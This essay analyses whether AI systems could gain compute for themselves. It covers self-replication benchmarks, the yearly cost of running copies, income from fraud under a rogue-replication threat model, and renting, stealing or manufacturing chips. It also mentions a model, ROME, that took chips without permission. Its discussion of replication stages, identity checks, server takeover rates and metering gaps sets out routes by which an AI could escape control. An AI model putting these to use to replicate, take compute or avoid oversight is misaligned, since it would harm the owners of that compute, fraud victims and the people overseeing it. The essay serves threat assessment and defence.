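The small number of known cases is weak evidence that such behavior is rare. Developers decide what to publish, and they may notice a break-in at another company more easily than a few misused chips in their own data centers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this is a comparison with earlier models, not a specific finding about compute. Anthropic has since begun setting up a regular process for reporting, outside system cards, what it learns about its models' behavior. This should make the record more complete.

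Anthropic also says it has renewed its efforts to remove training environments that reward misaligned behavior. An environment that rewards an agent for finishing a task, regardless of how many chips the agent takes, could teach it to take chips even if it has no lasting goals.

### Whether AI systems can copy themselves to other machines

A system that wanted to keep compute for itself would need some way to run on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, tests for this ability with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The tasks cover four stages:

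1. The system gets hold of a model's weights, the parameters that make up the model.
2. It obtains money and compute.
3. It installs the model on the new machines.
4. It keeps the copy running there.

The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were best at obtaining money and compute, such as by passing identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. They struggled to install copies and keep them running.

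UK AISI considered it unlikely at the time that any system would succeed in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete a series of steps without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four 13% of the time, before counting the risk of detection. At 90% per stage, it would complete all four 66% of the time. The real chances are probably not independent, but the example shows how quickly the overall chance of success can rise as a system becomes more reliable at each stage.

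Newer results suggest that the later stages have become easier. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, tested whether agents could break into vulnerable computers and start a working copy of a model there. The agents had to find their own approach each time. The best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 5% of the time in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%.

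The two sets of results are not directly comparable because Palisade tested different skills on different machines. Its targets had weaknesses that an agent could find, but a data center full of expensive chips should be much better protected. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI systems acting on their own.

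Claude installed Qwen, an open model that anyone can download, instead of a copy of itself, because it runs on servers where it has no access to its own weights. A system with a lasting goal would gain less from a copy of Qwen than from another instance of itself, because Qwen is weaker and would pursue the goal only if its instructions were good enough. An open model could install a copy of itself, since its weights are already public.

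These tests also measure ability, not inclination. By late 2025, UK AISI had seen no evidence that models try to replicate without instructions. ROME, which its developers reported on at about the same time, is consistent with this. It took chips but is not known to have copied itself.

### What the copies would cost

Suppose one copy of a model needs eight H100s, and each costs $3 an hour to rent. A year has 8,760 hours, so the copy costs

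8 × $3 × 8,760 ≈ $210,000 a year.

A thousand copies cost about $210 million.

The figure of eight chips is an assumption. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 640 gigabytes in total, which is enough to hold a model with about 500 billion 8-bit parameters and the text it is processing. A model the size of ROME would fit on a single H100, while one with a trillion parameters would need about sixteen.

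The price of a GPU hour is easier to check. OpenAI used 3 million GPU hours to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and three experts valued those hours at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). That is $1.33 to $5 an hour. Fortune's best guess of $7 million implies $2.33, close to the $2.40 that AI companies have paid on two- to three-year contracts. A new customer without a long contract could easily pay $3.

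| H100s per copy | Price per hour | One copy for a year | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $3 | $210,000 | $210 million |
| 8 | $1.33 | $93,000 | $93 million |
| 8 | $5 | $350,000 | $350 million |
| 1 | $3 | $26,000 | $26 million |
| 16 | $3 | $420,000 | $420 million |

One copy can do much more work than one person because a server can answer many requests at once. A thousand copies might therefore run tens of thousands of agents, which could be enough to do great harm, for example through fraud or cyberattacks.

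A thousand copies would still use a very small share of the world's compute. They would need 8,000 H100s, less than half a percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion to build, roughly 240 times the yearly rent for those chips at $3 an hour. Dylan Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year, which would pay for nearly 48,000 copies at the same hourly rate. Renting as much compute as OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that rate would cost about $45 billion a year.

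If all 8,000 chips were in one cluster with fast links, they could complete a training run with one to two times GPT-4's estimated compute in three months, depending on whether they used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. If they were scattered over hundreds of rented servers, they would spend most of a large training run waiting for data, but they could still run trained models, since each copy fits on one server. An AI system that held scattered compute could therefore copy itself much more easily than it could train a better successor.

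### Whether copies could pay for themselves

A copy running on eight H100s has to earn $24 an hour to cover the rent on them. A capable agent that works day and night on several tasks at once could plausibly earn that much. Anthropic was expected to earn about $1.50 for every dollar it spent on compute for its customers, and a copy with the same ratio would earn about $36 an hour.

But an independent system would have to compete for that work with companies like Anthropic, which have better models, long contracts for chips at lower prices, and customers' trust. If competition pushed the price of AI work down towards what it costs these companies, a system that paid more for its chips would lose money on every task. Mining cryptocurrency on rented chips wouldn't solve this problem, because if mining earned more than the rent, the chips' owners would usually mine coins themselves.

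Crime is a more plausible source of income because legitimate companies don't compete for it. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) analyzes AI agents that escape human control, earn money and use it to rent or buy more compute. It estimates that such agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of one common type of email fraud against businesses. At the prices above, each $210 million would pay for another thousand copies.

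METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. It thought customer checks would be an obstacle, but that capable agents could probably overcome them. It also thought the authorities would struggle to find all the compute if the agents hid it well.

This analysis assumes that the agents can already compete with human criminals. It also counts their income without subtracting the cost of moving stolen money and replacing accounts that banks have closed. Compute has also become harder to buy since 2024, because suppliers that have sold out can choose their customers. METR's conclusion seems right for hundreds of copies and perhaps for a few thousand, but much more doubtful for a population that could rival a leading developer.

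### Renting, stealing and manufacturing compute

An AI system could in principle rent chips, use other people's chips without permission, or have chips made. Customer checks, usage metering and the small number of chip suppliers affect each method differently.

| Method | Customer checks | Usage metering | Concentrated chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | Main obstacle | Shows how much a customer uses, but not always why | Few sellers of large clusters, so large orders stand out |
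| Stealing | Little effect, because the account belongs to someone else | Main way for owners to notice | Most of the best chips are in guarded data centers |
| Manufacturing | Factories know their customers | No effect on privately owned chips | Almost impossible to avoid |

Renting a small amount of compute is the easiest option. Developers can rent a few hundred chips within days, and 300 chips would be enough to run 37 copies. A cloud provider can ask customers to prove who they are, which an AI system can't do honestly because it is not a person or a company. In UK AISI's tests, models did relatively well on simplified versions of such checks, so simple checks at sign-up are probably not enough for large orders. A provider could also look into where the money comes from and talk to the people behind the company.

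Metering is less useful against a customer who pays. A cloud provider counts chip hours for billing, so it knows how many chips each account uses. But a paying customer who runs a language model all day looks much like thousands of others. Metering would help more if providers checked unusually large accounts against what they knew about the customer, or shared information when one of them closed an account. Once a provider has identified an account, it can switch off the machines immediately.

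Stealing compute avoids the payment and the identity check, and people already do it. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers accidentally left a system open to the internet for several days in March 2026. An attacker found a key on the system that lets its holder use AI models at METR's expense. METR suspects that the attacker was searching for such keys. Such a key gives access to a company's model on the company's own servers, so an AI system could use it to get more work done, but not to run a copy of itself.

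For that, it would have to take over servers, and owners would eventually notice missing capacity or unexplained bills. The number of copies it could maintain would depend on how long each one survived. If owners found each copy after three months on average, the system would have to take over about 333 new servers a month to keep a thousand copies running. At Palisade's success rate of 81%, this would take about 410 attempts a month. If owners found each copy after a week on average, the system would have to take over a thousand servers every week.

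Such a population could grow if each copy set up more than one new copy before the machine's owner removed it. Computer viruses spread this way, but they can run on almost any machine. A copy that needs eight H100s can run only on a small number of expensive servers, which their owners have good reason to watch. A model that fits on one GPU could run on many more machines, so better small models would make theft a more serious problem even if the number of chips stopped growing.

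Manufacturing chips is by far the hardest way for an AI system to get compute, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips and a new factory would take years to build. The system would need thousands of people to cooperate throughout that time, and suppliers would want to know whom they were working for. No AI system could do this in secret without a compliant company or government. It would face fewer obstacles if it first gained control of a company with its own factories.

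Because chip supply is concentrated, governments and suppliers have a good way to stop an AI system from accumulating billions of dollars' worth of new chips, but this does little to protect chips already installed. If hardware growth stopped, rents would rise, and at $6 an hour a thousand copies of the system would cost $420 million a year. Higher rents would also make stolen compute more valuable, so cloud providers would have more reason to improve security before a shortage than after it.
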